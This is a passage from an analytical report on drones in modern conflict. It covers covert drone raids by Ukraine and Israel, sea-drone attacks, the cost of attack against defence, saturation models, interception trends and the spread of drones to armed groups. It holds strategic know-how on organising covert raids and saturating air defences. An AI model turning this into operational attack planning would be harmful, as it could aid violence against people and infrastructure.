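This pattern comes from a biased selection of wars. People write about Mosul, Myanmar and Hezbollah because drones had striking effects in those conflicts. An insurgency that bought a few quadcopters, lost them to bad weather and went back to roadside bombs would rarely make the news. According to the introduction to Horsey and colleagues' article, more than 90 per cent of drone attacks by non-state groups take place in the Middle East and North Africa. Yet Horsey calls Myanmar the most active drone war after Ukraine. Both can be true only if the army carries out most of Myanmar's drone attacks or the count leaves out many rebel attacks.

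The bias can also hide successful uses. In 2021 Mozambique's interior minister said that militants had used drones to help aim during their attacks around Palma. Karen Allen reported this for the Africa Center, along with claims that al-Shabaab was scouting with drones in Somalia. Like the scouting flights in Mali, such uses seldom appear in counts of drone attacks.

A fairer comparison would start with every insurgency that was active in 2016, record when each one began using armed drones, and check whether it then gained more ground than groups that had none. Even that would probably overstate the drones' effect, because the groups that get them early tend to have money, foreign backers and safe places to train, and would have been more likely to gain ground anyway.

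## Hidden drone raids by states

States have also hidden small drones deep in an enemy's country and launched them next to their targets, much as guerrillas plant bombs. Ukraine and Israel both did this in June 2025, less than two weeks apart. Ukraine is weaker than Russia, but Israel has one of the strongest air forces in the world, so weakness isn't the only reason to use this tactic.

### Operation Spider's Web

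On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) launched 117 quadcopters from trucks parked near Russian air bases. Its targets were the bombers that fire cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities and the A-50 radar planes that help direct them. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* says the SBU hid the drones in wooden cabins and reportedly used Russian truck drivers who did not know what they were carrying. The SBU's own people had left Russia before the attack.

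Ukraine says it hit 41 aircraft, and President Zelenskyy said half were beyond repair, according to Komersant's *US denies Ukraine's figures on downed Russian planes*. American officials estimated that up to 20 were hit and around 10 destroyed, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). A senior NATO official quoted in Meduza's *Ukraine's 'Spiderweb' operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft, destroying at least 10–13* (2025) gave estimates close to Ukraine's figure for aircraft hit and the American figure for aircraft destroyed.

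*Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) gives the best public count, comparing officials' statements with analyses of satellite images and other footage. It lists seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and one An-12 cargo plane as destroyed. Outside estimates of the number of aircraft destroyed are similar, but estimates of the number damaged vary much more, probably because a hole in a wing is harder to see from above than a burnt-out plane.

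The percentages in news reports differ partly because they measure different things. Reuters' *Ukrainian attack damaged 10% of Russia's strategic bombers, Germany says* (2025) reports a German general's estimate that the raid damaged about 10 per cent of the strategic bomber fleet. Readers can roughly check this against a figure from the think tank CEPA, which says Russia had around 110 Tu-95s and Tu-22M3s at the start of the full-scale war.

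| Share | Aircraft counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | Those Ukraine says it hit, in Komersant | Russia's strategic cruise missile carriers |
| About 10% | Those the German general thought damaged, in Reuters | Russia's strategic bomber fleet |
| 10% | 11 bombers destroyed, in Liang | About 110 Tu-95s and Tu-22M3s in early 2022, in CEPA |
| 13% | Seven Tu-95MS destroyed, in Liang | About 52 in service in May 2025, in Liang |

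*From Autonomy to Swarms* (Kallenborn and Sullivan, 2025) mixes up separate figures when it gives the American count of 20 aircraft damaged, 10 of them destroyed, as roughly 34 per cent of the bomber fleet. Twenty aircraft would be 34 per cent of a fleet of about 60.

Russia lost more than 10 per cent of its usable bomber fleet, since many of the bombers it has left can't fly, and it no longer makes either type. Videos show drones hitting two A-50s, but the German general thought they were probably out of service already, according to StratNews Global's *Germany Says Ukrainian Strike Damaged 10% Of Russia's Strategic Bombers*. CEPA says the raid did not change Russia's position in the peace talks that followed.

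### Pilots, software and planning

Pilots in Ukraine flew the drones over Russia's mobile phone networks. Open-source autopilot software, popular with hobbyists, steadied the drones and kept them on course when a pilot briefly lost the signal (Chatham House, *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare*, 2025).

It is less clear whether software also helped with aiming. The SBU reportedly studied old bombers in a Ukrainian museum to find their weak points, and CSIS thinks it probably also used them to train image recognition software. CEPA considers this possible but knows of no direct evidence. At most, then, the drones had terminal guidance. Nobody has reported that they coordinated with one another, so this was a mass attack, not a swarm.

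The planning was more unusual than the technology. The SBU spent about 18 months on the operation and smuggled some 150 drones into Russia. CEPA infers that the agency also used satellite images, intercepted signals and informants. Ukraine had a practical reason to smuggle drones in, because Russian air defences had become much better at stopping its larger long-range drones.

### Whether an armed group could repeat it

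Experts seem to disagree about what non-state groups can do with drones. In *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web Shows Future of Drone Warfare*, Horowitz presents the raid as proof that almost any state or militant group can now carry out cheap precision strikes. Kallenborn and Sullivan think a non-state group would find an attack this complex "quite difficult". Both views can be right, because a precision strike on one airfield is far easier than a coordinated attack on bases thousands of kilometres apart.

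An armed group with trained pilots could probably manage the smaller version. The FLA has already attacked the buildings from which Mali's army controls its large drones, and Corey-Boulet and colleagues mention reports that Ethiopian rebels used drones in an attack on Addis Ababa in October 2026. Insurgents also have an advantage over the SBU because they already live in the country they are attacking. Many governments that fight insurgents have only a few combat aircraft, so losing two could hurt them more than losing eleven bombers hurt Russia.

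The full operation is probably beyond any armed group without a state's help. The group would have to keep a plan involving dozens of people secret for a year and a half, in a country whose security services are looking for them, and know which parked aircraft were worth hitting. Even the SBU, with its resources, destroyed aircraft at only two of the five bases it targeted. At one of the others, the truck caught fire and the attack failed.

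States can't repeat hidden drone raids at will. CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* predicts more of them, but notes that the attacker must first rebuild the network of people and suppliers that made the last raid possible.

### Israel's drones inside Iran

Israel used hidden drones to open an air war against Iran. ProPublica interviewed ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials, who said that about 70 agents inside Iran attacked air defences and missile launchers with drones and missiles at 3 a.m. on 13 June 2025. The agents were Iranians and citizens of other countries recruited by the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The Mossad had planned the attack for more than a year and trained the agents for about five months. It had also spent months smuggling parts for hundreds of quadcopters into Iran, according to FDD's *Israel's Mossad Smuggled Drone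 Parts Ahead of 'Operation Rising Lion'* (2025).

Some of the drones came from a secret base near Tehran, an Israeli security source says in Ynet's *Mossad planted kamikaze drone base near Iranian capital, major covert strike reveals*. They attacked ballistic missile launchers, and the Institute for the Study of War (2025) thinks this probably hampered Iran's first response. Iran still launched more than 100 drones of its own about six hours later.

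The agents' attack was small compared with the air campaign it supported. Some 200 Israeli fighter jets used more than 330 weapons against over 100 targets in the first attacks, and Israel lost no crewed aircraft in 12 days, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026).

The drones' contribution to this success is hard to judge. The officials who spoke to ProPublica called the agents' attacks pivotal, and one said the agents destroyed every air defence battery assigned to them. Iranian media said the agents missed their targets and fled. Israeli air strikes had also destroyed much of Iran's air defence in 2024, so Israel's fighters might have got through anyway, though perhaps with some losses.

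The operation also did not settle the conflict, since Israel and Iran were at war again by March 2026. Stanford CDDRL's *Yossi Melman on Israeli Intelligence*, an account of a talk by an Israeli writer on intelligence, is subtitled "Brilliant Tactics, Failed Strategy".

### Ukraine's raids at sea

In 2026 Ukraine attacked Russian ships far from the Black Sea, mostly with sea drones, uncrewed boats packed with explosives. In early March sea drones set fire to the *Arctic Metagaz*, a Russian tanker carrying liquefied natural gas in the Mediterranean, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian sea drones sink Russian warship in Libya, killing Russians and Libyans* (2026). On 21 November Ukraine hit a cargo ship in the Gulf of Finland, the *Sparta II*, which had once moved Russian military equipment out of Syria. The burning ship drifted into Finnish waters.

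The next day seven sea drones sank the Russian corvette *Merkury* in the port of Benghazi, in eastern Libya. The corvette, a small warship commissioned in 2023, had stopped there to refuel while escorting Russian cargo ships. Al Jazeera's sources said the explosion killed Russians and Libyans. Another sea drone hit the *Angara*, a cargo ship that Zelenskyy said was carrying weapons.

Zelenskyy's announcement was the first official admission that Ukraine had carried out an attack in Libya, according to MarineLink's *Ukraine Sinks Russian Warship in Libyan Port* (2026). Foreign minister Andrii Sybiha justified the attack by saying that Russia uses its bases and supply lines abroad, including in Africa, to sustain the war against Ukraine. That reasoning could apply to attacks on many other ports, and it would also apply to the training that Malian rebels say Ukrainians gave them.

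### Who did it, and from where

The attackers in hidden raids have so far wanted credit, so victims have had little trouble knowing whom to blame, though analysts often worry that they won't know. Ukraine published videos of its raids, and Israeli officials described theirs to reporters.

Accounts differ on where the drones used in Libya were launched. The SBU says it launched them from a "mother ship" in the region, according to Ya Libnan's *Ukraine sinks Russian warship in Libya as conflict spreads beyond Europe* (2026). The Associated Press's sources say they came from a Ukrainian-controlled base in western Libya, whose government is the rival of the one in Benghazi. If the sources are right, the western government helped Ukraine attack a ship in its rival's port, which could restart fighting between the two governments. The eastern government has asked the United Nations to investigate.

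An unclaimed raid would be harder to trace. After Spider's Web, the trucks blew up, the drivers knew very little, and the drones used software that anyone can download. Even without a claim, Russia could have guessed who was responsible, because it was at war with only one country. A state with several enemies might guess wrong, and a third party could take advantage of this to make two states fight.

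### The nuclear risk

The Tu-95MS can carry nuclear weapons, so attacking it is riskier than attacking an ordinary warplane. Keith Kellogg, then President Trump's envoy for Ukraine, told Fox News that the danger of escalation rises when a country hits part of an enemy's nuclear forces, because nobody knows how the enemy will respond. Russia's published doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons if an attack would prevent its nuclear forces from responding.

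Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response to Ukraine's drone raid, though the raid came nowhere near preventing it from doing so. The raid left Russia's land-based missiles and submarines untouched, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons with which to follow up.

A similar raid between two nuclear powers would be much more dangerous. In Iran, the attacks on the air defences came just before some 200 aircraft arrived. A government that saw small drones destroying its radars or bombers might have only minutes to decide whether missiles were coming next. CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots* warns that hidden weapons can shrink the time for managing a crisis from days or hours to minutes. Countries with missile submarines at sea can wait, because trucks full of quadcopters can't reach the submarines, but countries that keep a few nuclear weapons at a few known bases would be under more pressure to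 fire first.

### Guarding everything

Before June 2025, distance was Belaya's main protection. Now every base, radar and port within reach of a road may need guards against small drones, even thousands of kilometres from the front. The head of the US Air Force, General David Allvin, said the day after Spider's Web that Americans might wonder how they would cope with a similar attack. CSIS wants protection for critical civilian infrastructure as well as military bases, which would add many more sites to guard.

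More air defence missiles wouldn't solve the problem, since agents who are already nearby can attack the missile batteries, as they did in Iran. Hangars and shelters would help, and so would catching the agents before they attack, but hunting for them can also do harm. Iran responded to the raids with a huge hunt for spies, which New Lines Magazine says no doubt caught some innocent people. A government that treats every truck driver as a suspect also slows the economy, so even a failed raid can be expensive for the defender.

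### Irregular methods and regular wars

Sweetow (2026) argues in *The Evolution of Ukraine's Asymmetrical Combat Tactics* that Ukraine now fights as both a conventional army and an insurgent force. Ukraine uses sabotage, assassination and car bombs in occupied territory and in Russia itself, and Sweetow counts Spider's Web as part of the same campaign. This is a fair description of Ukraine's methods, but Spider's Web also required an intelligence service with a national budget and a safe capital to plan in, and insurgents rarely have either.

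People who think irregular methods are becoming dominant can point out that Israel chose them even though it had the stronger air force. Ukraine's raids have also spread to places where it has no army, and hit targets that its ordinary weapons had trouble reaching. Both cases resemble McFate's "sneaky war".

The other interpretation is that states are absorbing irregular methods, as they have before. Small British raiding parties destroyed more than 200 aircraft on desert airfields in 1941 and 1942 as part of a conventional war. CSIS's *Relative Superiority in the Drone Age* treats Spider's Web as a special operation of this kind. In Iran the drones cleared the way for an air force, and in Ukraine the raids supplement a large regular army.

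This second interpretation fits the evidence better. If hidden raids were replacing open war, they should be most common between states that otherwise avoid fighting each other. But Ukraine carried out its raids during a full-scale war, and Israel's raid started a 12-day war. The attackers also took credit, giving up the deniability that McFate values so highly. A series of unclaimed raids between countries at peace would be much stronger evidence for his view.

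## Attack costs, defence costs and how armies adapt

People think drones make attacking cheaper than defending, partly because a drone usually costs far less than the missile that shoots it down, and partly because hidden raids force a state to guard a huge number of places at once. In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues point out that much of the research on new weapons has assumed, without checking, that they favour the attacker. Checking takes only simple arithmetic, but armies seldom publish all the figures needed.

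### What a hit costs the attacker

Some drones never reach their targets and others arrive but miss, so a hit costs more than a drone. If *c* is the drone's price, *q* the share that the defence stops and *h* the chance that a surviving drone hits, then

cost per hit = *c* / ((1 − *q*) × *h*)

Suppose a drone costs $500 and half of the drones that get past the defences hit their targets. With no defence, each hit costs the attacker $1,000. If the defence stops 80 per cent of drones, only one in ten hits, and each hit costs $5,000. Each extra percentage point stopped adds more to the cost per hit than the one before. Stopping the first 10 per cent adds only about $110, while going from 90 to 95 per cent raises the cost from $10,000 to $20,000.

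These numbers are close to some reported ones. Peterson cites a Ukrainian drone operator's data for one part of the front in February 2026, which put the efficiency of FPV units at 50 to 60 per cent and that of artillery at 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. If efficiency means hits per drone flown, a $500 drone cost roughly $830 to $1,000 per hit. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, uses a more cautious hit rate of one in ten. He calculates that an army can build more than 130 FPV drones for the price of one Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, so it would still get 13 hits. This comparison overstates the drone's advantage, because one FPV hit often fails to destroy a tank.

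CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* used Ukrainian air force reports from September 2022 to December 2024, in which about 10 per cent of Shahed drones reached their targets. At $35,000 per drone, that comes to $350,000 per target struck, compared with around $1 million for the Kh-22, possibly Russia's most cost-effective missile. This makes Shaheds a cheap way to hit many fragile targets. But the Kh-22 carries about 20 times as much explosive, so each pound of explosive delivered by Shahed costs about seven times as much, which makes Shaheds an expensive way to destroy a strong target.

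The $350,000 figure is also uncertain. Estimates of a Shahed's price run from $20,000 to $80,000, which would put the cost per target between $200,000 and $800,000. The data mix real Shaheds with cheap decoys, so if many of the drones that failed were decoys, Russia spent less per target than calculated.

An attacker can also buy a drone that is harder to stop. On 6 December 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said his forces were stopping at least 95 per cent of propeller-driven Shaheds but only 80 per cent of the newer jet-powered ones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). On these figures, a jet-powered Shahed was at least four times as likely to get through. If the two types do similar damage, the jet-powered one is better value for Russia unless it costs more than four times as much.

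### Why price ratios mislead

Most published comparisons just divide the price of the interceptor by the price of the drone. News reports on the Red Sea often set a $2 million US Navy missile against a $2,000 Houthi drone. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* argues that this comparison is misleading. *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence*, from the NATO-linked research centre JAPCC, prices the Houthis' weapons at $30,000 and up and gets much lower ratios. For the 2026 Iran war, *Sheet XIII · Appendix*, a page on a personal website, quotes an estimate by Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, an American think tank.

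| Defender's weapon | Attacker's weapon | Defender's spending per attacker's dollar | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy missile, $2 million | Houthi drone, $2,000 | $1,000 | CSIS |
| Navy missiles, $2 million to $3.9 million | Houthi drones and missiles, $30,000 to $1 million | $2 to $100 | JAPCC |
| Patriot missile, $4 million | Shahed, $50,000 | $80 | Egmont Institute |
| The UAE's interceptors | Shahed | $20 to $28 | Grieco, in *Sheet XIII · Appendix* |
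| Ukrainian interceptor drone, $1,000 to $3,000 | Shahed, $35,000 | 3 to 9 cents | Prices from Peterson and CSIS |

The cost ratios range from 1,000 to 1 against the defender to about 35 to 1 in the defender's favour, so defence doesn't always cost more than attack. A ratio that favours the attacker doesn't show that defending is a mistake, because it leaves out the damage the drone would have done.

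Suppose a defender fires a $2,500 interceptor at a $500 drone that would otherwise have a 50 per cent chance of hitting its target. If the interceptor works 80 per cent of the time, it prevents 0.4 hits on average, so each prevented hit costs $6,250. Firing is worthwhile whenever a hit would do more than $6,250 of damage, even though the interceptor costs five times as much as the drone.

If a hit would do $20,000 of damage, the defender loses an average of $10,000 per drone by doing nothing. Using the interceptor reduces the average loss to $4,500: $2,500 for the interceptor and $2,000 for the hits that still happen. The attacker has spent only $500, so it still comes out ahead, but the defender has cut its losses by more than half. If a hit would do only $5,000 of damage, the interceptor isn't worth using.

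Peter Mitchell, a US Army air defence officer, makes a similar argument in Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor*, comparing a $4 million Patriot missile with the $2.5 billion destroyer it might save. The ship's value is a better comparison than the drone's price, but it usually overstates what the missile saves, since a small drone would rarely sink a destroyer. The defender should weigh the interceptor's price against the damage that one hit would probably do, including deaths and the time the ship would spend in repair.

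Some cost ratios are based on the wrong weapons. *Sheet XIII* estimates that the United States and its partners spent $5 billion to $10 billion in June 2025 defeating about 1,000 Iranian drones and 550 ballistic missiles. But the interceptors it lists are designed to stop ballistic missiles, so the total is little help in estimating the cost of stopping a drone.

Price ratios can also understate the defender's problem, because a country can run out of missiles long before it runs out of money. The United States produces 48 PAC-3 missiles a month for Patriot batteries, according to CSIS. The Armed Forces of Ukraine reported that Ukraine neutralised more than 4,800 Shahed-type drones in October 2026 (*Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*, 2026). Using one PAC-3 on each would have taken more than eight years of production at that rate. Any PAC-3 fired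 at a drone is also no longer available to intercept a ballistic missile.

Crews can't always choose the cheapest weapon. A warship sails with the missiles it loaded in port, mostly chosen for the worst threats it might meet. Shorter-range missiles cost less but can't protect merchant ships far away. The American destroyer *Gravely* used a cheap gun to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile, but only after the missile had come within a mile of the ship.

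### Saturation

The formula for cost per hit treats the share of drones that a defence stops as fixed. In practice it falls when too many drones arrive at once. The American naval officer Wayne Hughes developed a model of this for warships that fire missiles at each other. In its simplest form,

ships lost = (missiles fired accurately − missiles stopped) / hits needed to disable a ship

Missiles do damage only when there are more of them than the defenders can stop. Suppose ten ships can each stop three missiles, and one hit disables a ship. An attack with 30 missiles then disables no ships, 33 missiles disable three and 36 disable six, so near the limit, firing 9 per cent more missiles doubles the damage. Lanchester's law, which RAND used for its robotic fighters, has no such limit because it treats battle as continuous fire that nobody can intercept. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching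 Combat's Equations* (1991) instead describes missile exchanges as separate "pulses of combat power".

In *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, Hughes (1995) found that having more ships was the most consistent advantage. If one fleet's ships are twice as good at attacking, defending and surviving hits, the other fleet can match it with twice as many ships. He also found that results become unstable when ships have much more firepower than they can survive, so the stronger fleet can lose if the weaker one attacks effectively first.

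Sending drones together can lower the cost of each hit, because a defence can engage only so many at once. Suppose a defence can engage 30 drones at a time and stops 80 per cent of those it engages. If 50 arrive together, 20 go unopposed and, on average, 6 of the other 30 get through. If half of those 26 drones hit their targets, the attack produces 13 hits. If the same 50 drones arrive in ten waves of five, the defence can engage all of them, so on average 10 get through and 5 hit. The 50 drones cost $25,000 in total either way, but each hit costs about $1,900 in the first case and $5,000 in the second.

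This assumes the defence can reload between waves. If it has only 30 shots in total, attacking in waves also gives 13 hits, because the last 20 drones face no fire. Defenders therefore need enough weapons ready to fire and enough ammunition in reserve. They also need to share information, since two batteries that fire at the same drone waste half their capacity. FPRI's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025) argues that common equipment and shared data matter more than cheaper interceptors.

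The example suggests that the main benefit of a swarm is that its drones arrive together. Software could help coordinate their arrival, but the defence faces the same problem whether pilots or software do it.

Groups with few drones benefit less from attacking with them all at once. Ten drones would score one hit on average against this defence, whether they arrived together or separately. Against an outpost that can engage only two at once, ten arriving together would score about four. A small group might therefore saturate a weak outpost but not a well-defended base. The FLA's attack on Gao, which did no visible major damage, is loosely consistent with this.

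Hughes designed his model for ships. Davis applies it to land war, arguing that troops who gather in one place become a target for a salvo, so they have to stay dispersed until just before they attack. That describes the front in Ukraine well. But many FPV drones there arrive singly or a few at a time, which is closer to continuous fire than to a salvo, so the model fits them less well than it fits a large Shahed raid.

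More detailed simulations also find thresholds, but where they fall depends on the assumptions. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) simulated 50 attackers against 1 to 70 defenders to find the smallest number of defenders that would make the target almost completely safe. That number varied with how the model handled losses, and the simplest version allowed a physically impossible effect called "ghost-herding". Like the thresholds Clark and colleagues found, these numbers still need to be checked against real drones.

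### How defences work and how well they do

Jamming can be the cheapest defence, because one transmitter can affect many drones without using ammunition. Silveria and colleagues note that jammers need a lot of power, are hard to move and can interfere with other devices nearby. Jamming has little effect on drones that don't depend on a radio link or satellite signals. The success rate of jamming is hard to determine, because Ukraine's official figures often combine jammed drones with those shot down.

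Nets over roads and positions can catch small drones before they reach a vehicle. Some Ukrainian soldiers carry shotguns to protect others on the move, while crews with machine guns on pickup trucks wait for Shaheds. Microphones and other sensors around the country show the crews where the drones are heading. CSIS thinks this network helps explain why Ukraine stopped so many Shaheds without using an expensive missile on each. Peterson cites a success rate of 50 to 60 per cent for FPV drones, which suggests that defences at the front were doing much worse.

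Interceptor drones have changed the cost of defence more than anything else. They are small, fast drones that ram a larger one or explode beside it. Ukraine made roughly 100,000 in 2025, and its military credited them with about 70 per cent of downed Gerans by April 2026. These figures don't show how many interceptors it takes to stop one Geran, but even ten, at the top price of $3,000 each, would cost $30,000. That is less than CSIS's estimate of a Shahed's cost, so defending against Russia's main propeller-driven drone can be cheaper than attacking with it.

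Lasers burn through a drone's body or blind its camera, and microwave weapons disable its electronics. Mitchell reports promised costs of less than $10 a shot for Israel's Iron Beam and the American HELIOS laser. These figures exclude the price of the weapon. A laser that cost $10 million and destroyed 1,000 drones in its lifetime would cost $10,000 per drone, more than the price of several interceptor drones. A laser must hold its beam on one target at a time, and fog or dust weakens the beam. A microwave weapon can affect several drones at once, which would make it harder to saturate. Neither type yet has a published combat record comparable to that of guns or interceptors.

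Even a high interception rate can allow a lot of damage. In the 2026 Iran war, the United States and its partners intercepted more than 6,000 one-way attack drones, the Jerusalem Post reported. If that was 95 per cent of those that came, more than 300 got through. Air & Space Forces Magazine recommends hardened shelters, camouflage and spreading aircraft over more bases. Shelters reduce the damage from each hit, which is the part of Hughes's model that interceptors don't change.

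### The race in Ukraine's skies

Davis compares war to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Interception rates in Ukraine have followed that pattern.

| Period | Russian weapons | Share stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Air attacks, mostly by drone | 80.2% | Kossov |
| March 2026 | Air attacks, mostly by drone | 90% | Kossov |
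| September 2026 | Jet-powered drones | About 55% | President Zelenskyy, in Fenbert |
| A week in late November 2026 | Jet-powered drones | 77% | Vivdych |
| The same week | Other drones | 91% | Vivdych |
| Early December 2026 | Jet-powered drones | 80% | Drapatyi, in Fenbert |
| Early December 2026 | Older Shahed types | 95 to 100% | Drapatyi, in Fenbert |

Ukraine's interception rate improved early in the year (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*) as the country greatly increased its use of interceptor drones. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, report that interceptor flights rose by nearly 55 per cent between February and March, and that Russian attacks declined after May. Russia then switched to jet-powered drones that could outrun many interceptors, launching about 350 in June, 1,500 in July and 2,730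 in September. Harasym and his colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate this.

Ukraine has partly caught up with jet drones, but at a higher price. F-16 fighters now shoot down 40 per cent of the jet drones that Ukraine destroys, and Drapatyi says the fighters' missiles are in short supply. Cheap interceptor drones made Shaheds manageable, but they haven't yet done the same for jet drones.

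The percentages also don't show how many drones get through. Zelenskyy's figures imply that Ukraine failed to intercept about 1,230 jet drones in September. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) gives 255 for the week in late November, or about 1,100 a month at that rate. Ukraine was stopping a much larger share by then, but Russia was launching so many more that the number getting through had hardly fallen.

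Figures for single days are even less reliable. On 30 September Ukraine's air force reported a record 84 per cent success against jet Shaheds, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026), but the average for that month was about 55 per cent. Drapatyi's figure of 95 per cent for older Shaheds is also higher than the 91 per cent for non-jet drones in Vivdych's report. Nearly twice as many drones get through at 91 per cent as at 95 per cent.

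### Who adapts faster

How fast armies adapt depends on what has to change. Peterson writes that technologies at the front in Ukraine stay useful for only weeks, and that manufacturers send technicians to the front to make upgrades. Software and small parts can change that quickly. Building a faster interceptor in large numbers and training crews for it take much longer, and Ukraine hadn't finished doing so six months after the jets appeared in force.

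Rich armies are often slow to change what they buy. The Houthis began attacking ships in late 2023. More than two years later, in May 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, told the Senate that the United States had "flipped the cost curve". He said American forces had stopped using high-end weapons to shoot down Iranian drones, according to Times of Israel's *Brad Cooper*.

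Washington Examiner's *US has 'flipped the cost curve' in countering Iranian drones* quotes Cooper as saying that $35,000 drones were a thing of the past, because Iran's newer ones had jet engines and better sensors. He also said American forces were attacking with cheap drones, which made Iran use expensive weapons to stop them. The improvement he claimed therefore came partly from more expensive Iranian drones and Iran's own spending on defence, as well as from cheaper defences. He gave no total for what either side had spent.

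A poor army's main difficulty is the number of places it has to protect. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when both sides invest more, the attacker often gains first and the defender later. Suppose an army has 100 outposts and can afford to protect 50. Insurgents can attack the other 50, so the defences help much less than their number suggests. If the army can protect all 100, the same insurgents have no easy targets left. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this pattern may apply to drone swarms, though probably not to missile defence. Mali's army appears to still be at the stage where the attacker gains, since dedicated defences have rarely engaged the insurgents' drones.

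Cheap sensors could warn a garrison about drones, but even with a perfect detector it would still need a way to stop them. *DroneShield-AI* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a detector for African conflict zones that would cost about $500 to $780. In tests on recorded data, its radio sensor missed only 13 of 1,776 samples with a drone but gave false alarms on 14 of 384 without one. At that rate, checking once a minute would produce about 50 false alarms a day, and soldiers would soon ignore it. The radio sensor also can't detect a drone that sends no signal, and the combined system of radio, sound and camera hasn't been tested on matching data.

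Armed groups can change tactics quickly because they don't need a ministry's approval, and they only have to beat the defences at the place they attack. But they lack the reserves to keep this up. The commentator Austin Vernon gives the example of Hamas in Marginal Revolution's *Austin Vernon on drones (from my email)* (2024). Its drones succeeded on 7 October 2023 but were too few to defend it afterwards. Vernon expects drone warfare to get harder for small groups as drones need more specialised parts to get through electronic defences. A group that loses its two best technicians may also lose most of what it has learned, while a state can train replacements.

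The cost exchange works against armed groups when governments fly cheap drones too. At the prices used earlier, a government pays $1,000 per hit on fighters who have no defence, while the fighters pay $5,000 per hit on a base that stops 80 per cent of their drones. Guerrillas can make up for this by hiding, because the government must then also pay to find them. But a group that holds a town or gathers for an assault loses much of that protection.

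An armed group has its best chance before the army it is fighting gets basic defences against drones. Outside help ended that period in Mosul and Myanmar. An army without a rich ally could remain vulnerable for much longer, even if a larger state could easily afford the equipment it needs.

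## How drones, skills and autonomy reach armed groups

Armed groups do best with drones before the army they are fighting has basic defences, so how quickly they can start using them matters. They need four things, which spread in different ways. Aircraft and parts arrive by courier or smuggler. Flying and repair skills travel with people. Software costs almost nothing to copy but is harder to get working. Organisation, meaning the workshops, training and supply that keep drones flying month after month, hardly spreads because every group has to build its own.

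### How long the spread takes

Drones that proved themselves in Ukraine have reached armed groups elsewhere within about two years.

| Innovation | In Ukraine | Among armed groups |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drones | Large numbers by 2023 | HTS in November 2024, JNIM in February 2025 |
| Fibre-optic FPV drones | Russia fielded them in 2024 | Hezbollah in 2026 |
| FPV drones with terminal guidance | Mass production from September 2025 | No documented case |
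| Drones that choose their own targets | Reported test in 2024, Russian attacks in 2026 | No documented case |

Consumer camera drones spread about as quickly. Much better models appeared around 2013, and insurgents began scouting with them in 2014. But the table shows only early known cases, and a group that has carried out one attack can't necessarily attack every week. FPV drones also grew out of drone racing, so some groups may have learned from hobbyists' videos rather than from anyone who fought in Ukraine.

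If terminal guidance takes one to two years to spread, as FPV drones did, armed groups should start using it between late 2026 and late 2027. No cases are known yet, but it is too early to conclude from this that autonomy spreads more slowly than hardware.

### Which groups adopt drones

In *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, Chávez and Swed (2024) used data on 998 armed groups from 1995 to 2019 and found that a group's ties to other groups were the strongest predictor of whether it would adopt drones. They were testing the impression left by early research that armed groups with drones were mostly jihadists who held territory in the Middle East and had Iran's backing. Iranian sponsorship did make adoption more likely, and drug-trafficking groups and groups with more intensive attacks were also more likely to have drones.

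Ties may matter because skills are harder to get than aircraft. Anyone can buy a quadcopter, but a group learns faster from an ally with experience flying them. There are other possible explanations. Well-connected groups tend to be larger, and intelligence agencies watch them more closely, so researchers are more likely to hear about their drones. The data also end before armed groups had many FPV drones, and they cover groups that fly drones for any purpose, including propaganda, not just those that do damage with them.

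Armed groups probably depend less on state sponsors for drones than they used to. Chávez and Swed's *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones* dates the turning point to around 2013, when better consumer models allowed groups that had lacked the capacity to use drones to start doing so. Myanmar's rebels, for example, started without a state supplier, but they had territory where they could set up workshops.

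Islamic State had no friendly state behind it, but it had almost everything else a drone programme needs. It held cities with factories and universities, recruited people with technical training, and bought equipment from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. One front company handled more than $500,000 of drone-related purchases in the first half of 2016, enough to buy about 250 quadcopters at $2,000 each. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports that the group also created a specialised drone unit, and argues that groups innovate when they have both the intent and the technical capacity.

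Many more armed groups want to develop drones than are able to. Pakistan's Taliban has announced an "air force", and the Turkistan Islamic Party, a Uyghur militant group in Afghanistan, is emphasising drone development. Yet Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*, a summary of UN findings up to June 2026, reports that one government judged the Turkistan Islamic Party unable to manufacture advanced drones. *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, by Gartenstein-Ross, Jones and Shear, attributes the adoption of new technology to a group's ability to learn as an organisation. That would explain why two groups with the same quadcopters can get very different results.

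### Sponsors and trainers

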